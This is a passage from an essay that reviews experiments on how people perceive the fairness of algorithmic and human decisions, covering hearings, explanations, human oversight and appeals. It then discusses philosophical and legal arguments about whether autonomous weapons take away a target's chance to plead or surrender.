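On average, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points lower than the human's. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points, and reasoning that people could follow raised it by about the same amount.

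The researchers ran a second experiment in March 2021 with 5,086 people, using only the bail story, to find out whether a hearing before a human is worth more than one before a machine. Their estimates imply these average ratings:

| Who decided on bail | Without a hearing | With a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

The hearing before the algorithm added a little under a quarter of a point, and the hearing before a judge added just over a third. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, and Chen and his co-authors conclude that people don't regard a hearing before a machine as meaningless.

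That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not mean that the two hearings are worth the same. The margin of error allows for no difference, but also for a human hearing being worth about a third of a point more. In the first experiment, the machine's hearing added about 0.13, which could easily have been chance, while the human's added 0.47.

An algorithm that heard John also got a lower rating than a judge who didn't. It matched a judge's rating only when it heard him *and* its reasoning was easy to follow, while the judge offered neither. Chen and his co-authors call this "algorithmic offsetting". They suggest that an institution could use cheap machine hearings where people now get no hearing. For example, a prisoner whose case a board decides from documents alone might think a machine hearing no less fair, if he could also follow the machine's reasoning.

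They also asked participants what they thought of the decider, to see which beliefs explained the lower ratings for the algorithm. Although the story had described both deciders as highly accurate, participants thought the algorithm was less accurate, and this explained about 29% of the gap in perceived fairness. The belief that it was less thorough explained another 27%. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective explained 12%, and the belief that John had less opportunity to present his arguments explained only 2%.

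These percentages are rough because they depend on the assumption that nothing else, such as a general dislike of computers, affected both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. But if they are even roughly right, they support Galligan. People rate the machine as less fair mostly because they expect it to make more mistakes, and they may stop doing so if machines prove more accurate. People who think only a human can really listen would have expected voice and understanding to matter more.

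However, the experiment did not test a hearing that couldn't change the outcome. John loses, but nothing in the story indicates that he was bound to, so participants may have valued the hearing because it seemed to give him a chance. They were also judging what happened to a stranger. And people apply social rules to computers even when they know the rules don't fit. In research that Chen and his co-authors describe, people rated a computer more gently when the request for a rating came from that computer. So participants could have given a machine that appears to listen a better rating out of something like politeness, whether or not they believed it had considered what John said.

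The machine in these stories was also much cruder than today's language models, but people still seem to prefer human judges. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, showed 264 people a legal decision and varied what they were told about who had made it. Participants rated the decision significantly less fair when told an AI judge had made it.

People don't always prefer a human decision-maker. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a research review, found the evidence inconsistent. In one survey it covers, 54% of respondents thought AI would make fairer decisions and 33% thought humans would. In another study, people rated automated university admissions as fairer than human ones. Claims that people want a human to decide should therefore specify the kind of decision.

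### An empty reason

Perceived fairness would be a better guide to real fairness if people gave credit only for real consideration. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) used written reasons to test something close to whether people do this. They showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters about three requests. An asylum seeker wanted to move nearer to his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual nursery place for her daughter, and a graduate wanted to study for a master's degree in psychology.

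Some letters gave only the decision. Others added that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations", which is uninformative because it must always follow them. A third kind listed the general criteria, and the most detailed letters explained how these criteria applied to the person's case. An official had signed half of the letters, and the rest said the decision was fully automated.

On a seven-point scale, the empty sentence about regulations raised perceived fairness by 0.39 points when an official had decided and by 0.30 when a machine had. An explanation of the reasons for the particular decision raised it more, by 0.82 for the official and 1.22 for the machine. This shrank the gap in perceived fairness between official and machine from nearly 0.6 points to about 0.2.

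So people can tell a real reason from an empty one, and they noticed the difference more when a machine had decided. That supports Vredenburgh's view that explanations matter to the people who receive them. But when an official had decided, the empty sentence produced almost half the benefit of a real reason, though it required nothing of the authority.

A specific reason can also seem fair even when it isn't the one the person needs. Overall, participants thought letters that explained what had caused the decision were about as fair as letters that described what would have led to a different one. Nadia's letter about her income was the second kind, and she might well have thought it fair even though it didn't reveal the mistake in her file.

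### A human who barely looks

Institutions often respond to complaints about automation by adding a person to the process. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) studied this with stories about policing, school admissions and refugee placement, and found that more human oversight could make automated decisions seem fairer. The study left open how much the person has to do.

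*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants. In the experiments' stories, a human, an algorithm, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation decided on a sentence, bail or an arbitration claim. The human who saw the recommendation always had the final say. According to a notice of a seminar on the research in the Dutch law journal NJB, the human reviewed the case thoroughly in some versions and only briefly in others.

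Participants again thought the algorithm was less fair than the human. Adding a human with final authority removed the difference, even when that human reviewed the case only minimally. Demir and colleagues also found that people viewed decisions made by a human and an AI together much as they viewed decisions made by a human alone.

An institution that cares only about its ratings could therefore appoint someone to glance at each recommendation and approve it. Chen, Hermstrüwer and their co-authors call this danger "human-washing". If people accept a flawed system because a person appears to be in charge, they have less reason to look for its flaws or appeal against its decisions. They may then have less agency than under an openly automated system, where people who are told that a computer refused them at least know what to complain about. The danger is greater because human reviewers may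 rarely change anything, as the Polish clerks illustrate.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia raised a similar worry in 2022, which they call "false consciousness": people believe a procedure is fair when it isn't. They imagined long hearings that don't affect a machine's decision, and soothing but untrue explanations. They admit that their own idea of offsetting could be used this way. Nothing in their results suggests that we could tell from Helen's rating if a chatbot had no connection to the bank's formula.

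The reassuring effect of a human's presence was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals, possibly because people who expect officials to treat them badly find less comfort in having one involved. If so, the people most at risk from a careless reviewer may also be the least likely to be falsely reassured.

The participants may have cared more about who was responsible for the decision than about how long that person spent on it, in which case they weren't necessarily naive. A judge who has the final say can be asked to defend the decision, which on Darwall's account is part of what a demand requires. Helen could reproach him even if he had barely looked at her file. But this only makes him accountable. For Helen to have a voice, he must also consider what she says. The ratings can't show whether the participants had accountability or voice in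 mind.

A smaller experiment got a different result. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, had 267 people read about a bank refusing Kim a loan for a house or a holiday. The versions differed in whether the bank explained the decision, whether a human oversaw the algorithm, and what Kim could do next. In some versions Kim could do nothing. In others Kim could object and send new information to the original decider, or ask a different human to decide again on the same information.

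Being able to contest the refusal made the procedure seem fairer, and an explanation made people think the bank had informed Kim more fairly. Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human oversight affected perceived fairness. Further analysis suggested that oversight might make the process look less consistent and more open to bias.

The two results may differ partly because the human had a different role in each. Kim's bank sent a decision to an employee only if the algorithm was unsure of it, so perhaps nobody looked at Kim's application. In the 2026 experiments, a human made every decision. People may give credit for a human who decides, however quickly, but little or none for one who oversees the system. The smaller experiment also spread its 267 participants over 24 versions of the story, about 11 people to each, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

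Even when Kim could appeal, participants tended to rate the process poorly for voice and influence. A preliminary study with 58 people may help explain why. When asked what they would want to contest about a refused loan, 28 mentioned the facts the bank had used or the weight it gave them, while 10 mentioned the use of AI. An appeal like Helen's, which applies the same weights again, would let those 28 dispute only the facts.

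### Whether people want an appeal only to correct mistakes

People might consider a hearing, an appeal or a human reviewer fair only because they expect it to catch errors, so none of these experiments settles Galligan's challenge. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) designed an experiment to test this explanation in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* Their participants answered questions about systems that might judge them personally, so they were more like decision subjects than the readers of stories about John or Kim were.

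In the study, 1,919 job seekers in the United States each made eight choices between two hiring systems, picking the one they would rather be evaluated by. The AI could decide alone, screen out some applicants before a human chose among the rest, or make suggestions to a human who decided. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. A system could also include an explanation, a human evaluation from the start for anyone who asked (an opt-out), a human review after a rejection (an appeal), and an independent audit for bias.

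The researchers set each of these features at random. One pair, for example, offered an AI that decided alone and wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, or a human who decided with AI suggestions and wrongly rejected 30%. By comparing thousands of such choices, they could estimate how much each feature added to the chance that people chose a system:

| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
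|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides (instead of AI alone) | 0.287 |
| AI screens first, human decides (instead of AI alone) | 0.257 |
| Appeal to a human | 0.156 |
| Opt-out to a human from the start | 0.129 |
| Explanation | 0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | 0.068 |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |

The increase of 0.156 is about 16 percentage points: job seekers chose 58% of the systems that offered an appeal and 42% of those that didn't. Having a human decide affected their choices about as much as a large improvement in accuracy. The bias audit, which might improve the system but gives an individual nothing to use, mattered least.

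Huq prefers testing and correcting the whole system to giving each person a right to a human decision. These job seekers wanted accuracy too, but they did not treat an audit as a substitute for an appeal. The figures are averages over people with different preferences, so they don't show that any particular person would accept 20 more wrongful rejections in every hundred to get a human decision.

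The test of Galligan's explanation is how these values change with the error rate. Suppose an appeal corrects half of all wrongful rejections. Among 100 qualified applicants, it reverses 5 rejections if the system wrongly rejects 10, and 15 if it wrongly rejects 30. An applicant who wants an appeal only to correct mistakes should find it three times as useful with the worse system and want it noticeably more.

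The effect of an appeal on the job seekers' choices changed by only 0.001 between an error rate of 10% and one of 30%. Because a small or noisy experiment might miss a real change, Wang and colleagues decided in advance that a change of less than 0.05 in either direction would be negligible, and checked whether the whole range of plausible values fell within that bound. For appeals, the range was −0.020 to 0.022, which is within the bound. The ranges for the opt-out and the bias audit were too.

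Human involvement raised the chance that people chose a system by 0.285 when the error rate was 10%, by 0.289 at 20% and by 0.239 at 30%. It did not pass the test because, although the change of −0.046 between 10% and 30% looks small, the plausible values went down to −0.067. Under the error-correction explanation, the effect should have grown instead, because people would want a human more when the machine is worse. Wang and colleagues don't conclude that people want a human less as errors increase, because the change was no longer statistically significant when they analysed the data with another standard method.

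Another comparison supports the same conclusion. If a human decides after seeing the AI's suggestions, she can rescue a good applicant whom the AI would have rejected. If the AI screens first, she never sees that applicant. If people wanted a human to correct mistakes, their preference for the first arrangement should have grown as mistakes became more common. People slightly preferred it, but by about the same amount at every error rate.

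Wang and colleagues mention earlier research on both sides. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the changes they could make were too small to improve the forecasts much. These people were using the algorithm rather than being judged by it, but they too seemed to want some control for its own sake. By contrast, Nussberger and colleagues found in 2022 that people cared less about being able to understand an AI's decisions when the AI was more accurate, although they still cared somewhat at every level of accuracy tested.

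The job seekers' choices count against the simplest version of Galligan's explanation, that people want an appeal in proportion to the mistakes it will correct, but they leave several others open. Wang and colleagues raise two that they can't rule out. Applicants may lose faith in the appeal as errors increase, so that the lower chance of correcting each mistake cancels out the larger number of mistakes to correct. Or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the employer is careful and the system is better than its stated error rate.

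Respondents may also have answered too quickly to work out how many mistakes an appeal would correct. The average payment and hourly rate imply that the survey took about five minutes, and people comparing two lists of six features at that speed may just count "appeal available" as a point in a system's favour. The error rate strongly affected their choices, so they clearly noticed it, but they may not have used it to judge how much an appeal would help. Appealing also had no downside in the experiment, whereas real appeals take time and often fail.

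Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether job seekers would want an appeal when there is nothing for it to correct, which is its most important gap for the futility objection. Even the most accurate system in the experiment wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten. Job seekers didn't want an appeal more when the system made more errors, so they might want one just as much from a system that made none, but they might also lose interest once they were sure that nothing was wrong.

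Their appeals also went to a human, so the experiment didn't test whether people would value an appeal to a language model as much. A 2022 experiment by Lyons and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, hints that such an appeal might have some value. Rejected borrowers in that experiment cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

Huq suspected that the wish for a human decider is partly habit and will fade with the next generation. Three-quarters of the job seekers said that an AI had already evaluated them, and they wanted a human involved almost as much as the others did. The preference also did not vary detectably with age in a sample aged 18 to 79. This is some evidence against Huq, although people whose only experience of AI evaluation was repeated rejection might not have come to like it.

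To test the futility objection directly, researchers would have to tell people truthfully that a result was final, then offer them the chance to spend a little time responding anyway, to a human or to a machine. If many people accepted, that would be evidence they valued the response itself. If they accepted only when a human was listening, that would show a machine couldn't provide what they wanted. The best people to ask would be those who can't go elsewhere, such as Calvin Alexander, who has only one parole system to deal with. A job seeker who dislikes one employer's system can apply to another employer.

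## Does an autonomous weapon take away a chance that its target ever had?

A soldier attacked by an autonomous weapon has even fewer options than a prisoner like Calvin Alexander. Opponents of these weapons say that the soldier could have begged a human enemy for his life, and that a machine takes this chance away. Their critics make the futility objection more forcefully here than in any other dispute, because the victims of many modern attacks never see or hear the people who kill them.

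### Two complaints on the target's behalf

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who had investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, asks two questions about these weapons in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). The first is whether they can follow the law of war as well as soldiers do, for example by sparing civilians. The second is whether, even if they can, they should have power over life and death. The second question also applies to people the law lets an enemy kill, such as soldiers in combat.

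Heyns answers no to the second question, partly on the grounds that the weapon reduces a person to an object that has to be destroyed and that its target has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy".

The first claim is about how the attacker treats the target. Only the second, about pleading, concerns the target's agency, because it is about what the target can do. The first can be true without the second. An attacker could treat a sleeping soldier as an object, but the soldier loses no chance to plead, because he wasn't going to plead with anyone. A captor who laughs at a prisoner's pleas also treats him as an object, but still lets him plead.

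Other well-known texts against these weapons mostly make the first claim. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer urge campaigners to talk less about the danger to civilians and more about human dignity. They argue that better technology might remove that danger, and that stressing it implies that using the weapons against soldiers is acceptable. They write that such a weapon turns its victim into a "data point" and denies people a right to recognition as humans in death. They also worry that a society will lose touch with humanitarian norms if none of its members has to bear the burden of killing. None of these arguments depends on anything the victim might say or do.

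The philosopher Peter Asaro comes closer to the claim about pleading in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), but he is discussing courts. He describes due process as a right to question the rules and how officials apply them, and to appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding". That is much like the hearing Waldron defends, but no army lets an enemy soldier argue about whether he is a lawful target before it shoots at him.

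In war, Asaro places his demands on the attacker. A human with enough time, training and information must consider the lives at stake in each use of force and be accountable for the decision. He thinks a poorly trained person who hurriedly approves a list of targets may be no better than an automaton. But an officer could meet Asaro's standard by studying a man for a week without the man ever knowing, or having any voice in the decision or influence over it.

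Heyns makes the complaint about agency most directly, but his proposal doesn't fully answer it. He would allow autonomous weapons that remain under "meaningful human control", and he says that a human must deliberate at some point, though not necessarily about every release of force. A commander could deliberate carefully about whether to attack a trench and then send a weapon that kills the men in it one by one, and those men still could not plead with the weapon.

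### Artillery and cruise missiles

The standard reply to Heyns is that people can't plead with older weapons either. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus describes an artillery operator who fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions. The shell kills whoever happens to be near, and nobody may ever know why one soldier died and another didn't. Leveringhaus sees no moral difference between this and a machine that picks one of three enemy soldiers. He also mentions the NATO pilots who bombed Serbian forces from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war without seeing their targets.

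Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, another philosopher, adds a missile officer who fires at a set of coordinates 1,000 kilometres away and is unlikely to know who is there. A landmine kills whoever steps on it. Applied to pleading, the reply runs:

1. If a weapon is wrong because its target cannot plead, then every weapon whose target cannot plead is wrong.
2. The targets of artillery, high-altitude bombs and cruise missiles cannot plead.
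3. So either these weapons are wrong too, or a target's inability to plead does not make a weapon wrong.

An opponent of autonomous weapons could accept that the older weapons are wrong too. Sparrow notes that many people already feel uneasy about landmines and anonymous long-range killing, and that the comparison might increase their unease. But the treaty against landmines arose from their danger to civilians, not from a soldier's inability to plead with them. Someone who objects to every weapon that a target can't plead with must also object to artillery, and Leveringhaus thinks similar reasoning about dignity supports pacifism.

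Heyns anticipates part of this reply by admitting that many people about to die in modern war have no real chance of appealing to anyone. But he thinks the *hope* of such an appeal has never disappeared completely, and that autonomous weapons would end it. At present an attack must be lawful, and a human must also judge that it is warranted in this case. Soldiers sometimes hold back because an attack is "lawful, but it's awful". A machine that attacks whenever the law allows removes that human judgment.

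A man in a trench under shellfire has no chance of persuading gunners who can't see or hear him. The prisoners whose hearings had a 1% chance of freeing them were better off, because a small chance is worth more than none. The gunners might stop for reasons of their own, and he can hope that they will, but his hope depends on what he believes about them. If the army secretly automated the guns, he could go on hoping as before, and if someone told him, he might lose hope without losing any influence.

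Heyns thinks that knowing a machine may one day kill you is itself a harm, because it affects your dignity now. That may be a good reason to spare people from living under such weapons, but this loss of dignity is different from losing a chance to respond.

Heyns doesn't mention a plea in his main example of mercy either. In December 1943 Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot, could have shot down a damaged Allied bomber and qualified for a medal, but he escorted it to safety instead. He could have done this without any appeal from the crew. A person can receive mercy because of the state he is in or because of something he does, and only the second involves his agency.

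Heyns also compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. Louisiana's parole law is a milder example of the same kind of law. The comparison fits a soldier who would otherwise have faced an enemy able to see him and hold fire, but it does not fit the man in the trench, because a condemned prisoner has at least stood before a judge who could have listened if the law had allowed it.

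### Whether a soldier has any right to mercy

In *No Right To Mercy* (2020), the philosopher Maciej Zając thinks most arguments from dignity fail or are really arguments of another kind. He accepts as valid the argument that machines can't show mercy, by which he means sparing an enemy whom one may lawfully kill, but he finds it far too weak to justify a ban.

Zając holds that combatants have the rights that the law of war gives them. An enemy may not kill them needlessly or cruelly, and may not kill them at all once they have surrendered or can no longer fight. A soldier who keeps fighting has no further right to pity, so an army that sends a machine against him does not deny him anything it owes him.

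Zając also argues that mercy often harms people other than the soldier who shows it. When Confederate troops were fleeing Richmond across a bridge near the end of the American Civil War, the Union general Ulysses S. Grant decided not to shell them because he didn't have the heart to and expected to capture them soon. Over the next week, his men had to face the same troops in some of the most desperate fighting of the war. Grant at least had knowledge of the wider situation and the legal authority to put his men at risk, but a private who lets an enemy go has neither. Zając concludes that mercy from low-ranking soldiers on the just side of a war probably does more harm than good on average.

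He makes an exception for children and for people forced to fight under threat of death. In a case he takes from the writer Paul Scharre, a small unit watching a village in Afghanistan found that the Taliban were using a six-year-old as a spotter. The soldiers refused to consider killing the child, although sparing the child put them in danger. Zając replies that an army could instruct its machines to capture such people, since no soldier's life would be at risk. He also expects that armies will stop sending untrained conscripts and children to fight once machines make them useless. That seems optimistic, because a desperate army with no machines of its own may send them anyway.

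His argument about rights has the same gap as Huq's point about mercy. If one enemy soldier in fifty would have let a man go, a machine that never spares anyone takes away his 2% chance of survival, even if an army can justify doing so.

The argument about the downsides of sparing an enemy also assumes that the attacker's cause is just, so that mercy sets back something worth achieving. Zając says that soldiers shouldn't fight at all if their cause is unjust. But soldiers do fight in unjust wars, and their victims have the most to gain from an enemy who relents. Zając accepts that machines would never refuse an order because the war was wrong, and counts this as a valid concern about the consequences of using them rather than about dignity.

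### The attacker's freedom and the attacker's respect

Leveringhaus thinks that something is lost when autonomous weapons replace soldiers, though he doesn't think these weapons pose a special threat to dignity. Soldiers have often chosen not to fire on an enemy, even under orders. Once an autonomous weapon has picked a human target, it carries out its programming, and nobody can revise the decision to kill. He calls this the Argument from Human Agency. The argument doesn't require the target to have a right to live, because a permissible killing can still be undesirable, and pity can be a good motive for not killing.

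Leveringhaus himself limits the argument. Some supervised weapons leave their operators so little time to intervene that the freedom barely exists, although even a pilot at 15,000 feet has to decide whether to press the button. The argument also doesn't rest on a right, so saving enough lives could outweigh it. He thinks supporters of the weapons have to prove that the number of lives saved is large.

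The freedom Leveringhaus wants to protect belongs to the attacker. The pilot has it even if everyone below is asleep, so it doesn't depend on what the target can do, and his argument doesn't directly address the target's agency. The attacker's freedom still matters to the target, because a plea can only work on someone who is free to hold back. A shell may be in the air for a minute, but an autonomous weapon could search an area for hours after the last human decision. If a soldier throws away his rifle during those hours, nobody who could change the decision is watching.

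Sparrow puts the problem in terms of respect. He follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought that even in war a person must treat those he attacks as subjects and so maintain an "interpersonal" relationship with them. If the robot does the killing, that relationship is missing, because in a sense nobody has decided that this person should die. But Sparrow doubts that a robot can be the killer unless it is a moral agent. It may be more accurate to regard it as the means by which an officer kills, in which case the relationship is between the officer and the target. If a missile officer can have such a relationship with strangers 1,000 kilometres away, it is unclear why an officer who launches a robot couldn't.

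So Sparrow falls back on a second argument. What counts as respectful treatment depends partly on convention, and surveys find that many people are hostile to letting robots kill. He interprets this hostility as a widespread belief that sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin. He compares it to mutilating a dead enemy, which is wrong because it expresses contempt, even though it causes no suffering and societies differ about what counts as mutilation. Sparrow grants that an argument based on convention is weaker than critics of the weapons might like, but he thinks it is enough to justify a treaty.

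His comparison shows that this second argument isn't about agency, since a corpse can't do anything and mutilating it takes no chance away from the dead man. The first argument is closer to the subject, because Nagel wanted an attacker to address his enemy as someone who could understand what was happening to him. But an attacker can have that attitude towards someone who has no opportunity to answer. A sniper, for example, might have it towards a man who never learns that the sniper is there.

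Zając doubts that soldiers have this relationship in almost any form of modern combat, and he doesn't see why the victims of an attack should need one with their attackers before they may defend themselves. Michael Haiden (2025), a doctoral researcher in ethics, also points to a problem with the argument from convention in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*. He imagines a newspaper sending a critic with no appreciation of music to review a pianist's concert. That seems disrespectful, but the pianist might be pleased if the critic is widely read and the review will help the pianist's career. Haiden thinks that people should settle which acts express respect before they argue that autonomous weapons violate dignity.

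### Why a surrender is more than a plea

An enemy may refuse a soldier's plea for his life, but is no longer permitted to kill him once he surrenders. Sparrow cites Article 41 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which protects anyone who has shown that he wants to surrender or who is otherwise out of the fight, for example because of his wounds. Even Zając, who recognises no right to mercy, calls the right not to be killed after surrendering absolute.

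Surrender therefore gives a soldier influence in the full sense, because it changes what his attacker is allowed to do next, whether or not the attacker pities him. A weapon that can't recognise surrender takes a real chance from him if he would otherwise have faced someone who could.

Recognising surrender is difficult for a machine. Sparrow suggests that engineers might program a weapon to detect a white flag, or that armies might agree to have soldiers carry a "surrender beacon" that signals when they have stopped fighting. Recognising incapacity is even harder, because an unconscious man may look like one lying in ambush, and a ship holed below the waterline may look normal on radar although the whole crew is working to keep it afloat. Machine perception has improved greatly since Sparrow wrote in 2016, but ten years later the ICRC still saw a significant risk to surrendering and wounded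 fighters in realistic combat. The unconscious man has a right that the weapon may violate, but unlike a man who raises his hands, he has made no response for it to ignore.

Haiden answers the complaint about pleading by pointing to surrender. He argues that if engineers program a weapon to stop once people lay down their arms, surrendering to it could be more predictable than surrendering to humans, who may abuse, torture or kill their prisoners. It might also be less humiliating, because the soldier would only be doing what makes the machine stop. Haiden accepts that some weapons, such as intelligent missiles, may be unable to stop when people surrender, and says that states could ban them.

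This answer works for a soldier who is willing and able to surrender in a way the machine is built to recognize. It doesn't help one who is running away with his rifle and begs for time to escape, since he is asking for mercy that the law doesn't require. A fixed signal also lets a soldier influence the decision without giving him a voice in it, much as a borrower can raise a credit score by paying off a card. A man with two broken arms who shouts that he gives up has surrendered, but a weapon that detects only raised hands would not register his surrender.

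In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022), Kahn proposes that using such a weapon respects human dignity if and only if the weapon acts as a responsible combatant would. A responsible combatant would understand the shout, so the weapon has to respond to it too. This standard doesn't require the weapon to feel anything, and Kahn leaves open whether any weapon can meet it.

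Zając claims that an enemy who obeys the law never limits a soldier's option to surrender. He blames the soldier's own commanders, who may punish attempts to surrender or choose a form of combat, such as submarine warfare, that makes surrender hardly possible. But an attacker who sends a weapon that can't recognise surrender also limits the option. Zając can agree, because he defends only weapons that comply with the law. His point about commanders also raises a problem for surrender beacons, since an officer who doesn't want his men to give up could confiscate the beacons.

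Machines might also make surrender safer. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose case for autonomous weapons Sparrow discusses, argues that a robot can take greater risks than a soldier to be sure of its target, because it has no life to protect and feels no fear or anger. Heyns agrees that a robot could move closer to an unknown person and fire only if fired upon. A frightened soldier might shoot a man who was reaching into his jacket for a white cloth, while a robot could wait to see what he took out. But Heyns expects the arms market to favour weapons that use as much force as the law allows, so armies might not buy robots that wait.

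### What the weapon replaces

Whether a particular soldier loses a chance depends on who or what would have attacked him otherwise. The table assumes that the autonomous weapon ignores both surrenders and pleas.

| Attack that the autonomous weapon replaces | Could the attacker notice a surrender? | Could a plea move the attacker? | What the target loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry at close range | Usually | Sometimes | The chance to surrender and a small chance of mercy |
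| Drone whose pilot watches through a camera | Often, until the pilot fires | Occasionally, if the target can make himself understood | The same chances, though smaller |
| Artillery aimed at a position that nobody is observing | No | No | Nothing |
| Cruise missile fired at coordinates | No | No | Nothing |

The standard reply to Heyns is right about the last two rows, which is enough to refute the general claim. In the first two rows, however, people do lose a chance.

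A weapon that recognises surrender changes the comparison. Suppose infantry attack 1,000 soldiers at close range, and 120 of the soldiers try to surrender. The attackers accept 100 of these surrenders and shoot the other 20 soldiers out of fear or revenge. They also spare 5 soldiers who never surrendered, out of pity. So 105 soldiers survive because an attacker held back.

Robots that recognised 95% of surrenders would spare 114 of the 120, none of them out of pity, which is nine more than the infantry spared. Robots that recognised only half would spare 60, 45 fewer than the infantry. The better robots would give soldiers more control over whether they survived, since surrendering would work more reliably, although the five who depended on pity would be worse off.

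If the same robots replaced unobserved artillery, even the worse ones would improve the soldiers' position. Nobody firing unobserved artillery can see a soldier surrender, so every surrender that a robot recognised would be one that would have had no effect before.

The reasons armies want autonomous weapons affect which row applies. Sparrow points out that an enemy can jam the radio link to a piloted drone, and a drone that picks its own targets doesn't need one. Such a drone may replace a pilot who was watching, in which case the target could lose the chance that the pilot would call off the attack. Nobody could have called off the drones sent to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, whatever the people there did. But if jamming would have kept a piloted drone away, the alternative may have been a shell or no attack at all.

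Sparrow also expects autonomy to be useful for submarines, because they have to avoid radio contact in combat. The crew of a submerged submarine has almost no way to surrender, so an autonomous attacker would take away little chance that they had. Leveringhaus expects armies to prefer targets such as submarines, tanks and radar stations, because he doubts that machines can reliably tell soldiers from civilians. A tank crew, however, can surrender by climbing out with their hands up if someone nearby can see them.

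### The argument in the treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), some of the treaty's member states have taken up Heyns's reasoning about dignity. But that reasoning had little effect on the 2018 report from the talks. Rosert and Sauer found that five of the report's ten guiding principles were legal and that none mentioned human dignity.

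In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, noted in August that the deadline had arrived and asked whether the world would meet it. Ramesh Jaura (2026), in *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control*, wrote the same month that governments still had to decide whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions.

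The law of war already protects fighters who surrender or are wounded, so governments can act on the ICRC's warning about them without first agreeing whether a soldier who is still fighting has any claim to mercy.
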